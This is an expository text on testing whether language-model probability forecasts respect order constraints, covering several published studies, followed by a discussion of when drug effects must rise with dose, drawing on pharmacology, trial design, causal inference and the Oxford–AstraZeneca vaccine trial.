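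They also propose a *frequentist metric*, which compares a drop with the sampling error of an honest forecaster. Imagine someone who simulates the future *n* times and reports how often the event happens. If the true probability is *T*, the reports vary from one set of simulations to the next with a standard deviation of √(*T*(1 − *T*)/*n*). Two reports about nearly equal probabilities will therefore sometimes come out in the wrong order by chance. For nested events in the wrong order, the metric is

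(*p* − *q*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + 0.001),

and for pairs in the right order it is zero. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are certain. Paleka and colleagues set *n* to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, which makes the limit 0.129. The forecasts about the army score 0.316, or more than six standard deviations.

| Drop | Arbitrage metric (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist metric (fails above 0.129) |
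|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 0.0493 | 0.316 |
| 40% to 30% | 0.0111 | 0.149 |
| 11% to 1% | 0.0571 | 0.303 |
| 1% to 0% | 0.0101 | 0.096 |

Both metrics treat a drop from 11% to 1% as much worse than one from 40% to 30%. Paleka and colleagues defend this feature and criticise the mostly linear measures in earlier work by Fluri and colleagues, which scored errors of equal size the same anywhere on the scale. Their view makes sense for rare disasters, where an 11% risk and a 1% risk call for very different precautions. But the arbitrage metric can fail a forecaster for a trivial difference near the ends of the scale. It fails a model that answers 1% for one deadline and 0% for the next, although both answers may only amount to "very unlikely". The frequentist metric passes this pair. Such disagreements seem to be uncommon in practice. When Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini model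 on nested questions, the failure rates under the two metrics differed by at most two percentage points.

The figure of 400 simulations is a choice about how strict to be, and Paleka and colleagues say it does not estimate any actual forecaster's noise. A model whose answers vary more than 400 simulations would imply will fail some pairs by chance. Measuring that variation requires asking the model the same question repeatedly.

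### Noise

Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Fluri and colleagues found some variation even at a *temperature* of zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. They therefore asked each question three times at temperature zero and six times at a temperature of 0.5, and used the median answer. One outlier, perhaps from a misread question, barely affects the median.

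To find out how much of the inconsistency was noise, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, word for word, and compared the spread of its answers with the spread across four different wordings. Exact repetition produced strong violations in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for the reworded questions. Noise therefore explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in that experiment. Noise may matter more for a series of dates, where neighbouring forecasts may be only a few points apart and a small error can reverse their order.

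Researchers disagree about whether noise should count against a model. Fluri and colleagues argue that it should when the stakes are high, because answers that vary at random are unreliable whatever the cause. Paleka and colleagues reply that an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not worthless. Which view is right depends on how people will use the model. Someone who asks once and acts on the answer is fully exposed to the noise, so a test of single answers is appropriate. If the aim is to learn whether the model has contradictory beliefs, testers should average out the noise first.

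When a model answers each question several times, a tester also has to decide what must be in order. The most lenient rule requires only that a rising series can be made by picking one value from each question's range of answers. Fluri and colleagues found a GPT-4 series that failed even this. They require the medians to be in order, and for models that give ranges they describe a stricter rule that both ends of the range must move in the right direction. A model would break that rule if it expected the 100-metre record to be between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030, because the upper end rises when it should fall.

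Language models also tend to round probabilities to multiples of 5%. Rounding can't reverse two answers that are in the right order, though it can make them equal. It can enlarge a small reversal if the two answers fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as when 52.6% and 52.4% become 55% and 50%.

Noise alone is more likely to reverse at least one pair in a longer series. Suppose a model's underlying forecast rises by 5 points from each date to the next, and each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. With two dates, the answers are in the wrong order about 12% of the time. With five dates, at least one pair is reversed about 43% of the time. If the underlying forecast is the same for every date, as it should be when one early referendum settles the matter, the chance of a reversal is 50% with two dates and over 99% with five.

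This affects any test that fails a whole series for one reversed pair. Filbry and colleagues, for example, count the share of question sets that allow a Dutch book, and a single reversal is enough to allow one. Such rates are comparable only between series of the same length. The share of wrong pairs and the mean hinge violation are averages, so they do not grow in this way as the tester adds dates.

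A common remedy is a *tolerance*, which means ignoring drops below a certain size. Fan, Sun and Zhao, for example, ignored price drops of up to 0.02 on Polymarket. But small drops can add up. A series of 70%, 61%, 52%, 43% and 34% falls by 9 points at each step, and each of the four neighbouring pairs scores below the arbitrage threshold of 0.01. The first and last forecasts, which are 36 points apart, score 0.139. A tester who allows a tolerance should therefore check all ten pairs, although checking neighbours is enough when the tolerance is zero.

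Averaging several runs reduces noise, and real drops still count as violations. In the example with an error of 3 points, the six-run averages for two dates would be in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time, and a series of five would contain a reversal less than 1% of the time. Averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes on every run.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that such lasting errors are common. When they combined ten independent runs of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, the mean hinge violation fell by 53%. If they averaged the runs and the errors were independent and roughly normal, the noise should have shrunk to about a third of its original size. If noise alone had caused the reversals, the violation would then have fallen by at least 68%. The smaller reduction suggests that the model's underlying forecasts for some of the nested questions were in the wrong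 order.

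## How often language-model forecasters break the order

Published error rates for language models vary widely, largely because researchers ask different kinds of questions and count errors differently. The rates also depend heavily on whether a model answers each question in a separate conversation or sees its earlier answers. A useful comparison is the rate random guessing would produce under the same rules.

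### Records and running totals

The oldest figures date from 2023, when Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 their 50 questions about records and running totals, each for five different years. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers contained strong violations in 21 of the 50 series (42%) and GPT-4's in 8 (16%). Five different numbers in random order would contain a strong violation 82.5% of the time.

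The average violation score, which also reflects milder errors, was 0.23 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.11 for GPT-4, compared with 0.5 for random order. Ties can inflate this average but can't produce a strong violation on their own, so GPT-4 made real errors in at least 8 series.

The prompt included a worked example that suggests how such errors can arise. It estimates how many people will have climbed all 14 of the world's 8,000-metre peaks by 2030, starting from 44 climbers in 2021, adding 2.5 a year for nine years, and rounding the result to 67. A model that used the same starting point and growth rate for every date could never break the order, because more years always add more climbers. But each question starts a new calculation. Suppose a model assumes 2.5 new climbers a year when asked about 2036, and 1.5 a year when asked about 2040. Either rate might be reasonable, but the model would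 forecast about 82 climbers for 2036 and about 73 for 2040, and the total cannot fall.

Raising the temperature to 0.5, which makes answers more varied, lowered the rate of strong violations to 26% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 12% for GPT-4, possibly because the researchers took the median of several runs. Runs at temperature zero are nearly identical, so an odd assumption in one is likely to appear in all. At 0.5 the assumptions differ more, and the median discards extreme forecasts. The drop may also be due to chance, since it amounts to eight series for GPT-3.5-turbo and two for GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues conclude that temperature had no significant effect.

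Their experiment with word-for-word repetition doesn't show how much of the 42% was noise, because it used probability questions and compared repetition with rewording. GPT-4 wrote some of the 50 questions itself, and the researchers suspect that this made the test easier for it. If so, its true error rate is higher.

### Claims made more specific or more general

The same rule applies to claims without a date or a threshold. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, had GPT-4o write 517 claims of uncertain truth. One example is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o then wrote a narrower version of each claim, which implies the original, and a broader version, which the original implies.

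The researchers checked every version by hand to avoid edits that make the comparison too easy. For example, adding that left-handed people are also more than twice as tall narrows the claim, but any reasonable model would rate the new claim near zero.

Seven models then rated the claims. Each rating was the average of five answers. The table shows how often each model failed to rate the narrower claim below the original or the broader claim above it.

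| Model | Errors on narrower claims | Errors on broader claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 54.8% | 48.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.2% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 26.0% |

The figures for GPT-4o come from 100 pairs of each kind, and those for the other models from 400. Random guessing without ties would give 50%.

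Freedman and Toni used a strict constraint, so giving both versions of a claim the same probability, such as 70%, counted as an error. They argue that every edit in their data changed the true probability. Even if they are right, the change could be less than one percentage point, and models usually answer in whole points. The table counts ties as errors, so it overstates how often the models reversed the order. Ties may also explain why Gemma 7B did worse than a coin toss on narrower claims.

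Another of their methods gives a rough idea of how much ties matter. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers averaged the five numbers the model was most likely to write, weighting each by its probability. In their example, the model is most likely to write 95 but might write 90 or another number, and the average is 94. Such averages seldom tie. With this method, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 34% to 24% on narrower claims and from 26% to 17% on broader ones, and GPT-4o mini improved by similar or slightly smaller amounts. Fewer ties probably explain part of the improvement, although the averages may also be less noisy. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference on average.

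Every model made more errors on narrower claims than on broader ones, although in both tests one claim implies the other. Extra detail may make a claim sound more convincing while making it less probable. GPT-4o may also have changed the claims more when it broadened them, which would have made those pairs easier to rank. The error rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

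### Pairs of nested forecasting questions

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters on nested events, using questions about real news. They took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, all due to be settled between May and August 2024. GPT-4o turned these into pairs in which one event implies the other, and a language model then checked the pairs and removed those that did not fit. The forecasters answered the two questions in each pair separately.

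OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, failed 27% of the 200 pairs from forecasting sites and 18% of the 300 pairs from news articles. These rates use the arbitrage metric, whose threshold of 0.01 excludes small reversals. A forecaster who picked both probabilities uniformly at random would fail about 42% of pairs, so o1-mini failed only about a third fewer of the forecasting-site pairs than random guessing would.

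Many of these errors may come from the same instability that appears when a model answers a reworded question. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini gave clearly different probabilities to two wordings of one question 56% of the time. If two nested events have nearly equal true probabilities, such differences should put them in the wrong order about half as often, or 28% of the time, and the actual rate was 27%. For the news questions, the same calculation gives about 26%, but the actual rate was 18%, perhaps because those nested events differed more in probability. The lower failure rate on nested pairs therefore doesn't show that models handle them better than rewordings.

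### Separate chats and a single conversation

In October 2026 Filbry and colleagues published a direct comparison of asking forecasting questions separately and asking them together. They wrote ten series of nested questions with six thresholds each. In one series, the questions are whether Russia will control at least 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the Donbas region of Ukraine at the end of October 2026. Others are about the price of Bitcoin, attendance at American baseball games and the poll ratings of the British party Reform UK.

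They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which both reason before answering, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not. In one condition, the model answered each of the six questions in a new chat. In the other, it answered them all in one conversation, with its earlier answers visible. The table shows some of the reversed pairs from separate chats.

| Model | Event | Forecast for the easier threshold | Forecast for the harder threshold |
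|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% or 75% of the Donbas | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Russia controls at least 70% or 75% of the Donbas | 70% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 or $140 on any day in 2026 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 or $140 on any day in 2026 | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia's share price closes below $140 or $130 on any day in 2026 | 30% | 60% |

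Even the mildest of these violations, 70% followed by 80%, scores 0.013 on the arbitrage metric, above the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a pair of forecasts as failing.

Filbry and colleagues also tested reworded questions and negations, with ten sets of questions for each. When the questions were in separate chats, the models failed more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed only 3 of its 30 sets and Gemma 4 failed 1, and Qwen 2.5 also improved markedly.

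The single-conversation totals count violations of all three rules, so they give only upper limits on order errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the order in at most three of its ten series, and Gemma 4 in at most one. With so few series, a model that fails one in ten could plausibly have a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Half of the series concern financial prices or valuations, so the results are weaker evidence about politics or sport. The large drop between the two conditions is much better supported than any exact rate.

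The failure rate in separate chats is high partly because a single reversed pair fails a whole series of six. A series in random order would pass only once in 720 tries on average. The researchers also took only one answer to each question, at a temperature of 0.7, so they did not average out the noise.

None of the experiments so far tested the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, and their rates need separate measurement.

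### What agreement within one conversation shows

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a "persistent common representation" across chats. On this view, a model works out a new estimate for the Donbas in each chat rather than looking up a stored forecast, and the estimates differ. It can take its earlier answers into account once they are visible.

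The results fit this explanation, but the models could also have merely kept each answer no higher than the last. In the single conversation, the questions ran from the easiest threshold to the hardest, so a model could pass by comparing its new number with the previous one, which was still visible, without having a stable forecast about the war.

In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability for control of at least 70% of the Donbas and 80% for control of at least 75%. Suppose that in a joint conversation it gives the same answer as before to whichever question comes first, then adjusts its other answer to fit.

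| Which question comes first | At least 70% of the region | At least 75% of the region |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 60% | 60% or lower |
| At least 75% | 80% or higher | 80% |

Both conversations pass the test, yet their answers differ by at least 20 percentage points on each question, so at least one set of answers is badly wrong. The inconsistency is now between the two sets rather than within one, so testing a single conversation can't reveal it.

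A tester could check for this by asking the questions in several orders, each in a new conversation. A model with a stable forecast should give about the same probabilities every time, while the probabilities from a model that mostly adjusts later answers to fit earlier ones should depend heavily on which question came first.

Some indirect evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negated questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. The rise amounts to only five questions out of 104 and may be chance. If answering two questions together had given the model a steadier view of the event, its answers to reworded questions should have become more consistent too, but there is no sign that they did.

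This matters less for the use that interests Filbry and colleagues, which is models that revise their beliefs about scientific hypotheses as experimental results come in. The model receives all the evidence and gives its probabilities in the same conversation, so they need it to be consistent only within that conversation. They also limit their conclusion to the tests they ran.

Someone who needs probabilities for several deadlines should ask for them together, since forecasts in the right order are easier to use. Asking in separate chats is better for testing whether the forecasts deserve trust. If two chats give 60% and 80% for the same deadline, the user learns that the model's estimate is unstable, which a single ordered series would have hidden.

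### People and markets

The four experiments tested only language models, so they provide no human error rates on the same questions, but people are known to make similar mistakes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named one such mistake the *conjunction fallacy*: judging a combination of two things more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known example, a description of a woman called Linda suggests that she is a feminist. Most people then rate it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller.

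People make this mistake even when they see both statements side by side. Gemini and Gemma seldom fail in a single conversation, but that does not show that they reason better than people. The description of Linda leads people towards the wrong answer, whereas questions about 70% and 75% of a region make the order obvious. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

People tend to give nearly the same probability for short and long periods. This doesn't break the order by itself, but when the probabilities are that close, a little noise can.

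Prediction markets offer a human benchmark. In 0.6% of daily Polymarket readings, a contract with a later deadline was clearly cheaper than one with an earlier deadline. But traders can see all the prices at once, so they are more like a model that sees its earlier answers than one that starts each question in a new chat.

### Whether orderly forecasters are more accurate

Violations would be especially useful if people could use them to judge which forecasters to trust before the outcomes were known. Paleka and colleagues tested this on versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, some instructed to reason step by step. They compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations were also less accurate.

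The researchers added a comparison with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The ranges in the table come from the two metrics, arbitrage and frequentist.

| What the Brier score is compared with | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on nested events | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Violations on conditional probabilities | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
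| Violations on all ten rules combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| Errors on the MMLU exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The test on nested events was a slightly worse guide than the exam to which models forecast well, even though the exam has no questions about the future. The test's correlation with forecasting performance on forecasting-site questions was 0.51, but with only 14 forecasters, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. The uncertainty is even greater than this range suggests, because several of the 14 are the same model with different instructions.

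Conditional probabilities were a much better guide. The probability that *A* and *B* both happen must equal the probability of *A* multiplied by the probability of *B* if *A* happens, whereas the rule for nested events allows a wide range of values. A forecaster who divides every correct probability by ten therefore passes every test of order but fails this one. If the correct probabilities are 80% for *A*, 50% for *B* if *A* happens, and 40% for both, that forecaster gives 8%, 5% and 4%, but 8% multiplied by 5% is only 0.4%.

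Exactness can't be the whole explanation, though. The rule for negations also requires an exact value, and violations of it correlated negatively with the Brier score on news questions (−0.36 and −0.13). Perhaps conditional questions test a skill closer to the one forecasting needs, because a model has to judge how one event affects another. Luck may also have played a part, since the best of ten tests tends to look better than it is, but the conditional test did well on both sets of questions and with both metrics, which makes luck less likely.

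Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models tend to do well on both. Brier scores also depend on how recent a model's training data is, so a strong model with older data may forecast worse than a weaker one with newer data. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules did not reliably improve its accuracy.

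The correlation also compares whole forecasters, so it doesn't show that the forecasts a model puts in the wrong order are less accurate than its others. The questions were settled within a few months, so it doesn't establish that consistency indicates accuracy over longer periods either. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 further checks built from questions about events up to 2028, but nobody can compare these checks with accuracy until the outcomes are known.

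The test on nested events may become less informative as models improve. In the 2023 experiments by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4 committed fewer than half as many strong violations as GPT-3.5-turbo on nested events, which were records and running totals. On conditional probabilities, the rate of strong violations fell only from 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 58.8% for GPT-4. The two tests use different scores, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the nested-events test was easier and left less room to distinguish between good forecasters.

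## When effect must rise with dose and when it need not

We expect 400 milligrams of a painkiller to relieve at least as much pain as 200 because of how drugs act on the body, not because the axioms of probability require it. This expectation holds for some drugs, outcomes and dose ranges but not for others.

### Why the usual curve rises and levels off

A *dose-response curve* gives the size or probability of an effect as a function of the dose. Pharmacologists often describe it with the Emax model, a form of the Hill equation:

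*E*(*D*) = *E*₀ + *E*max × *D*ʰ / (*ED*₅₀ʰ + *D*ʰ).

Here *D* is the dose, *E*₀ is the effect without the drug, *E*max is the largest effect the drug can add, and *ED*₅₀ is the dose that adds half of that. The exponent *h* determines how steep the curve is.

Suppose a painkiller can lower pain by at most 60 points on a 100-point scale and lowers it by 30 points at a dose of 200 milligrams.

| Dose (mg) | Pain relief if *h* = 1 | Pain relief if *h* = 3 |
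|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 | 40 | 53.3 |
| 800 | 48 | 59.1 |

Both columns increase with each higher dose, but beyond 200 milligrams each doubling adds less than the one before. With *h* = 3, going from 400 to 800 milligrams adds fewer than 6 points.

The shape follows from the way many drugs work, which is by attaching to proteins called receptors. Drug molecules attach at a rate proportional to their concentration *C* and to the number of free receptors. They detach at a rate proportional to the number of occupied ones. When the two rates balance, the share of occupied receptors is

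*C* / (*C* + *K*),

where *K* is the concentration that fills half of them. A higher concentration always fills more receptors, but each increase fills fewer than the last because fewer are free. If the effect is proportional to the share of occupied receptors, and the concentration is proportional to the dose, this gives the Emax curve with *h* = 1.

Binding is only one step between dose and effect. For the effect never to fall as the dose rises, a larger dose must also produce at least as high a concentration at the receptors, filling more receptors must never weaken the effect, and the drug must do nothing else at high doses that counteracts the effect.

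### Curves that change direction

In *hormesis*, a low dose stimulates a process that a high dose suppresses. Very small amounts of the weedkiller glyphosate, for example, make some plants grow faster. Toxicologists disagree about how common hormesis is, especially in people exposed to radiation.

For essential nutrients, the risk of illness follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as a person eats more. Too little selenium can damage the heart muscle, and too much causes hair loss.

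A bell-shaped curve can arise even when binding follows the standard formula. One end of a drug called a PROTAC attaches to a protein that causes disease, and the other attaches to part of the cell's waste-disposal system. The drug forms a bridge between them, and the cell destroys the protein. At high concentrations, the two targets usually bind separate drug molecules, so few bridges form. If both ends bind equally strongly and independently, and the drug far outnumbers the proteins, the number of bridges is proportional to *C*/(*C* + *K*)². This number peaks at *C* = *K* and falls to about a third of its peak at ten times that concentration.

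A more common exception is an outcome that subtracts harm from benefit. Suppose the painkiller with *h* = 1 also has side effects that subtract 3 points for every 100 milligrams. The net benefit is 24 points at 200 milligrams, 28 at 400, 24 at 800 and about 5 at 1,600. Pain relief and side effects both keep rising with the dose, but the difference between them peaks at around 430 milligrams. A tester therefore has to specify the outcome, because a constraint that the score must rise with dose is safe for "pain relief" but wrong for "how well the patient feels".

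The assumption that effect rises with dose is easier to defend when the outcome is narrow. In *Addressing the Cold-Start Problem for Personalized Combination Drug Screening*, De Mathelin, Tosh and Tansey (2025) predict how many of a patient's tumour cells survive different drug combinations in the laboratory. Every drug in their library kills cells, so they assume that a higher dose does not raise cell survival "in expectation", which allows for noise in individual measurements, and they built this assumption into their network. It is reasonable for cells in a dish, but it does not extend to the patient's survival, because the same drugs also damage healthy tissue.

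### Raising the dose in early trials

In a phase I trial, investigators give a new drug to a small number of people, mainly to find a safe dose. In cancer research, they have traditionally looked for the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose at which the rate of severe side effects is acceptable. They start with a low dose and increase it, assuming that toxicity does not fall as the dose rises.

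The traditional method, known as 3+3, treats patients in groups of three. If none of the first three has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patents get the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of them has a severe side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the investigators stop and usually choose the dose below. They don't try higher doses because they assume those are at least as toxic.

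If the true chance of a severe side effect at some dose is *p*, the trial moves past that dose with probability

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

This is 91% when *p* is 10%, 49% when it is 30%, and still 17% when it is 50%. Once investigators know that one dose is too toxic, they can infer from the order which others to avoid, but results from groups this small often mislead them about whether that dose is too toxic.

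The *continual reassessment method*, introduced in 1990, uses the order to combine results from all doses. In one version, investigators first guess the toxicity of each dose, such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%. They then raise all five numbers to the same power, which they re-estimate as results come in. If side effects are more common than expected, the power might fall from 1 to 0.7, and the estimates become 12%, 20%, 32%, 48% and 62%. With a target of 20%, the next patient gets the second dose instead of the third. Raising the numbers to a common positive power preserves their order, so the estimated toxicity rises with the dose whatever the results.

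In trials of two drugs together, the dose combinations are only partially ordered. Raising both doses should not reduce toxicity, but when one dose is raised and the other lowered, investigators need data or further assumptions to decide which combination is safer.

Choosing the highest tolerable dose also assumes that more of the drug keeps doing more good. This assumption was reasonable for older chemotherapy, but it can fail for drugs that block a single target in the cancer cell, because once they block nearly all of it, a higher dose adds little except side effects. Suppose 40% of tumours shrink at 100 milligrams and 41% at 400, while severe side effects rise from 5% to 25% of patients. Investigators running a trial with a toxicity target of 25% would select 400 milligrams. The response rate never falls in this example, so the weak constraint holds, but the investigators wrongly treat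 it as a strict one under which every increase in dose brings a worthwhile gain. In 2021 the American drug regulator, the FDA, started Project Optimus to encourage developers of cancer drugs to compare several doses before choosing one.

### One patient, the average and the observed pattern

"The effect rises with the dose" can be a claim about one person, a population average, or a pattern in medical records. In *Testing Monotonicity of Mean Potential Outcomes in a Continuous Treatment*, Hsu, Huber and colleagues (2021) write *Y*(*t*) for the outcome a person would have at dose *t*, and μ(*t*) for the average of *Y*(*t*) over everyone. A person receives only one dose at a time, so nobody can observe a person's whole *Y*(*t*) curve.

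If no individual's dose-response curve falls, the average can't fall, but a rising average doesn't show that everyone benefits. If a higher dose improves the outcome by 10 points for 90 people and worsens it by 20 points for the other 10, the average rises by 7 points.

For each dose, medical records contain only the outcomes of the people who received it. Suppose a hospital has 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease, and its doctors give the high dose to most of the severe cases.

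| Patients who recovered | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Severe cases | 3 of 10 (30%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All cases | 75 of 100 (75%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

The high dose does better in both groups, yet recovery in the pooled data is 21 percentage points lower among patients who received it. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. The cause is *confounding*, because severity affects both the dose patients receive and their chance of recovery. The pooled figures therefore mostly compare mild cases with severe ones.

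A fair comparison uses the same mix of patients for both doses. *VCNet and Functional Targeted Regularization for Learning Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2021) defines the average dose-response curve as *E*(*Y* | do(*T* = *t*)), where "do" means that someone sets the dose to *t*. The calculation averages the expected outcome for each kind of patient at that dose over all patients, whatever dose they actually received. Half of the hospital's 200 patients are severe cases, so the low dose would cure (80% + 30%)/2 = 55% of all patients and the high dose (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%.

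This calculation is valid only if every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every dose and the recorded characteristics are enough to remove the confounding. If doctors had given the high dose to every severe case, the records would contain no evidence about severe cases on the low dose. If nobody had recorded how ill the patients were, only the misleading 75% and 54% would be available.

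Those two figures are still the right forecasts if the forecaster knows only which dose a patient at this hospital received. The high dose is evidence that a patient was severely ill, so the right forecast for her is 54%. A language model that gives a lower chance of recovery for the high dose may be treating the dose as evidence of severity, which is not an error. A tester can prevent the confusion by describing the patient fully and stating that only the dose changes.

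Models trained on medical records can also learn the wrong dose effect. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (2026) compares models that predict a patient's total exposure to a drug over time. After training on data in which the dose had been adjusted to the patient, one model's predictions for the same patient at 350 and 850 milligrams showed a dose effect 0.46 times the true one. For another model, the ratio was 0.81. An order test could easily miss this distortion, because an effect of half the right size can still have the right sign.

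### Testing whether an average ever falls

Hsu and colleagues developed a statistical test of whether the average response never falls as the dose rises. They divide the range of doses into equal intervals, first two, then three, and so on, and compare the average response in each interval with the averages at lower doses. If the dose-response curve never falls, neither do these averages. The reverse is also true for a continuous curve, so the comparisons together lose no information.

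Raw averages would reproduce the hospital's pooled figures. The researchers therefore give more weight to people whose dose was unusual for someone like them. At the hospital, only 10% of severe cases received the low dose, so each of those ten patients counts as ten. The weighted number of recoveries on the low dose is 72/0.9 + 3/0.1 = 110 out of 200, or 55% again. Hsu and colleagues combine such weights with a model that predicts the outcome, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in either.

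The test divides each difference between two intervals by its sampling error, squares the falls, and counts rises as zero. It then compares the weighted total with the totals that sampling error alone would usually produce. A total too large to explain by chance is evidence that the average response falls somewhere.

Hsu and colleagues applied the test to Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The dose was the number of hours of training in the first year, from 40 to 3,000, and the outcomes included earnings and employment about four years after entry. They found no significant evidence that more training ever worsened these outcomes, and clear evidence against the hypothesis that more training never improves them. When they split the range into three, they found evidence against this second hypothesis only in the lowest part, up to 1,000 hours. Above that,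 the data were compatible with both hypotheses, as they would be if the curve levelled off.

The test can miss a fall, especially where few people received a high dose. The result also depends on the recorded characteristics accounting for confounding. More motivated participants may have stayed in training longer and would have earned more anyway, which could make a flat curve appear to rise. A rising average could also conceal harm to a minority, although the researchers describe a version of the test for people with particular characteristics.

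### The vaccine that seemed to work better at a lower dose

In November 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca reported that their COVID-19 vaccine appeared to work better when the first of its two doses was smaller. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021) reported that vaccine efficacy, the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the risk of illness, was 62.1% after two standard doses and 90.0% after a low dose followed by a standard one. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.010).

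The researchers had not planned to compare a lower dose with the standard one. Two methods of measuring the amount of virus in a batch of vaccine disagreed, and the researchers set the dose using the method from their earlier trial. Participants then had milder side effects than expected, and the team discovered that another ingredient had distorted the measurement, so the first participants had received less than half of the standard dose. With the regulator's approval, the researchers kept these people in the trial and gave later participants the full dose.

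The trial randomly assigned people to the vaccine or a control injection, but not to a low or standard first dose, so the two vaccine groups differed in other ways. Everyone in the low-dose group was aged 18 to 55, while the standard-dose group included older people. The low-dose group also waited longer for the second injection, a median of 84 days, compared with 69 days for the standard-dose group in Britain and 36 days in Brazil. Among British participants aged 18 to 55 who had waited more than eight weeks, efficacy after two standard doses was 65.6%, and the difference from the low-dose group was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.082). The 90.0% figure was also imprecise because it was based on only three cases among vaccinated people and 30 in the control group.

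The same team found a smaller gap after adding another month of data (*Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose*, 2021).

| Vaccine schedule | Data up to | Efficacy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose, then standard dose | 4 November 2020 | 90.0% | 67.4% to 97.0% |
| Two standard doses | 4 November 2020 | 62.1% | 41.0% to 75.7% |
| Low dose, then standard dose | 7 December 2020 | 80.7% | 62.1% to 90.2% |
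| Two standard doses | 7 December 2020 | 63.1% | 51.8% to 71.7% |
| Two standard doses less than 6 weeks apart | 7 December 2020 | 55.1% | 33.0% to 69.9% |
| Two standard doses at least 12 weeks apart | 7 December 2020 | 81.3% | 60.3% to 91.2% |

People who received two standard doses at least 12 weeks apart were about as well protected as the low-dose group. Among participants aged 18 to 55, antibody levels after two standard doses were more than twice as high with the longer gap as with a gap of under six weeks. The researchers concluded that the longer interval might partly explain the low-dose result.

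They did not claim to have settled the matter. Participants were not randomly assigned to a gap between doses either, and the confidence intervals for short and long gaps overlap. A smaller first dose could also have a real advantage. The vaccine uses a harmless virus as a carrier, and immunity to the carrier could make the second dose less effective. The researchers had suggested that a low first dose might provoke less of this immunity.

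The unexpected order of the results led the researchers to examine the timing of the doses, which turned out to matter for planning vaccination campaigns. Anyone who assumed that effect must rise with dose would have dismissed the 90% figure as a mistake, and taking it at face value might have led to halving everyone's first dose. Britain's regulator authorised two standard doses.

### Asking language models about doses

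No published study appears to have tested whether a language model's answers move in the right direction when only the dose, body weight or kidney function of the same patient changes. Such a test would be easy to build, but the right direction depends on the drug. The kidneys remove many antibiotics from the blood, so a patient with weaker kidneys should not normally need a larger maintenance dose of these drugs. But furosemide, which increases urine production, has to pass through the kidneys to reach the place where it acts, so patients with weak kidneys often need more of it. The right direction can also depend on the units. A heavier child usually needs at least as many milligrams in total but may need fewer milligrams per kilogram, because small children often clear drugs faster for their size.

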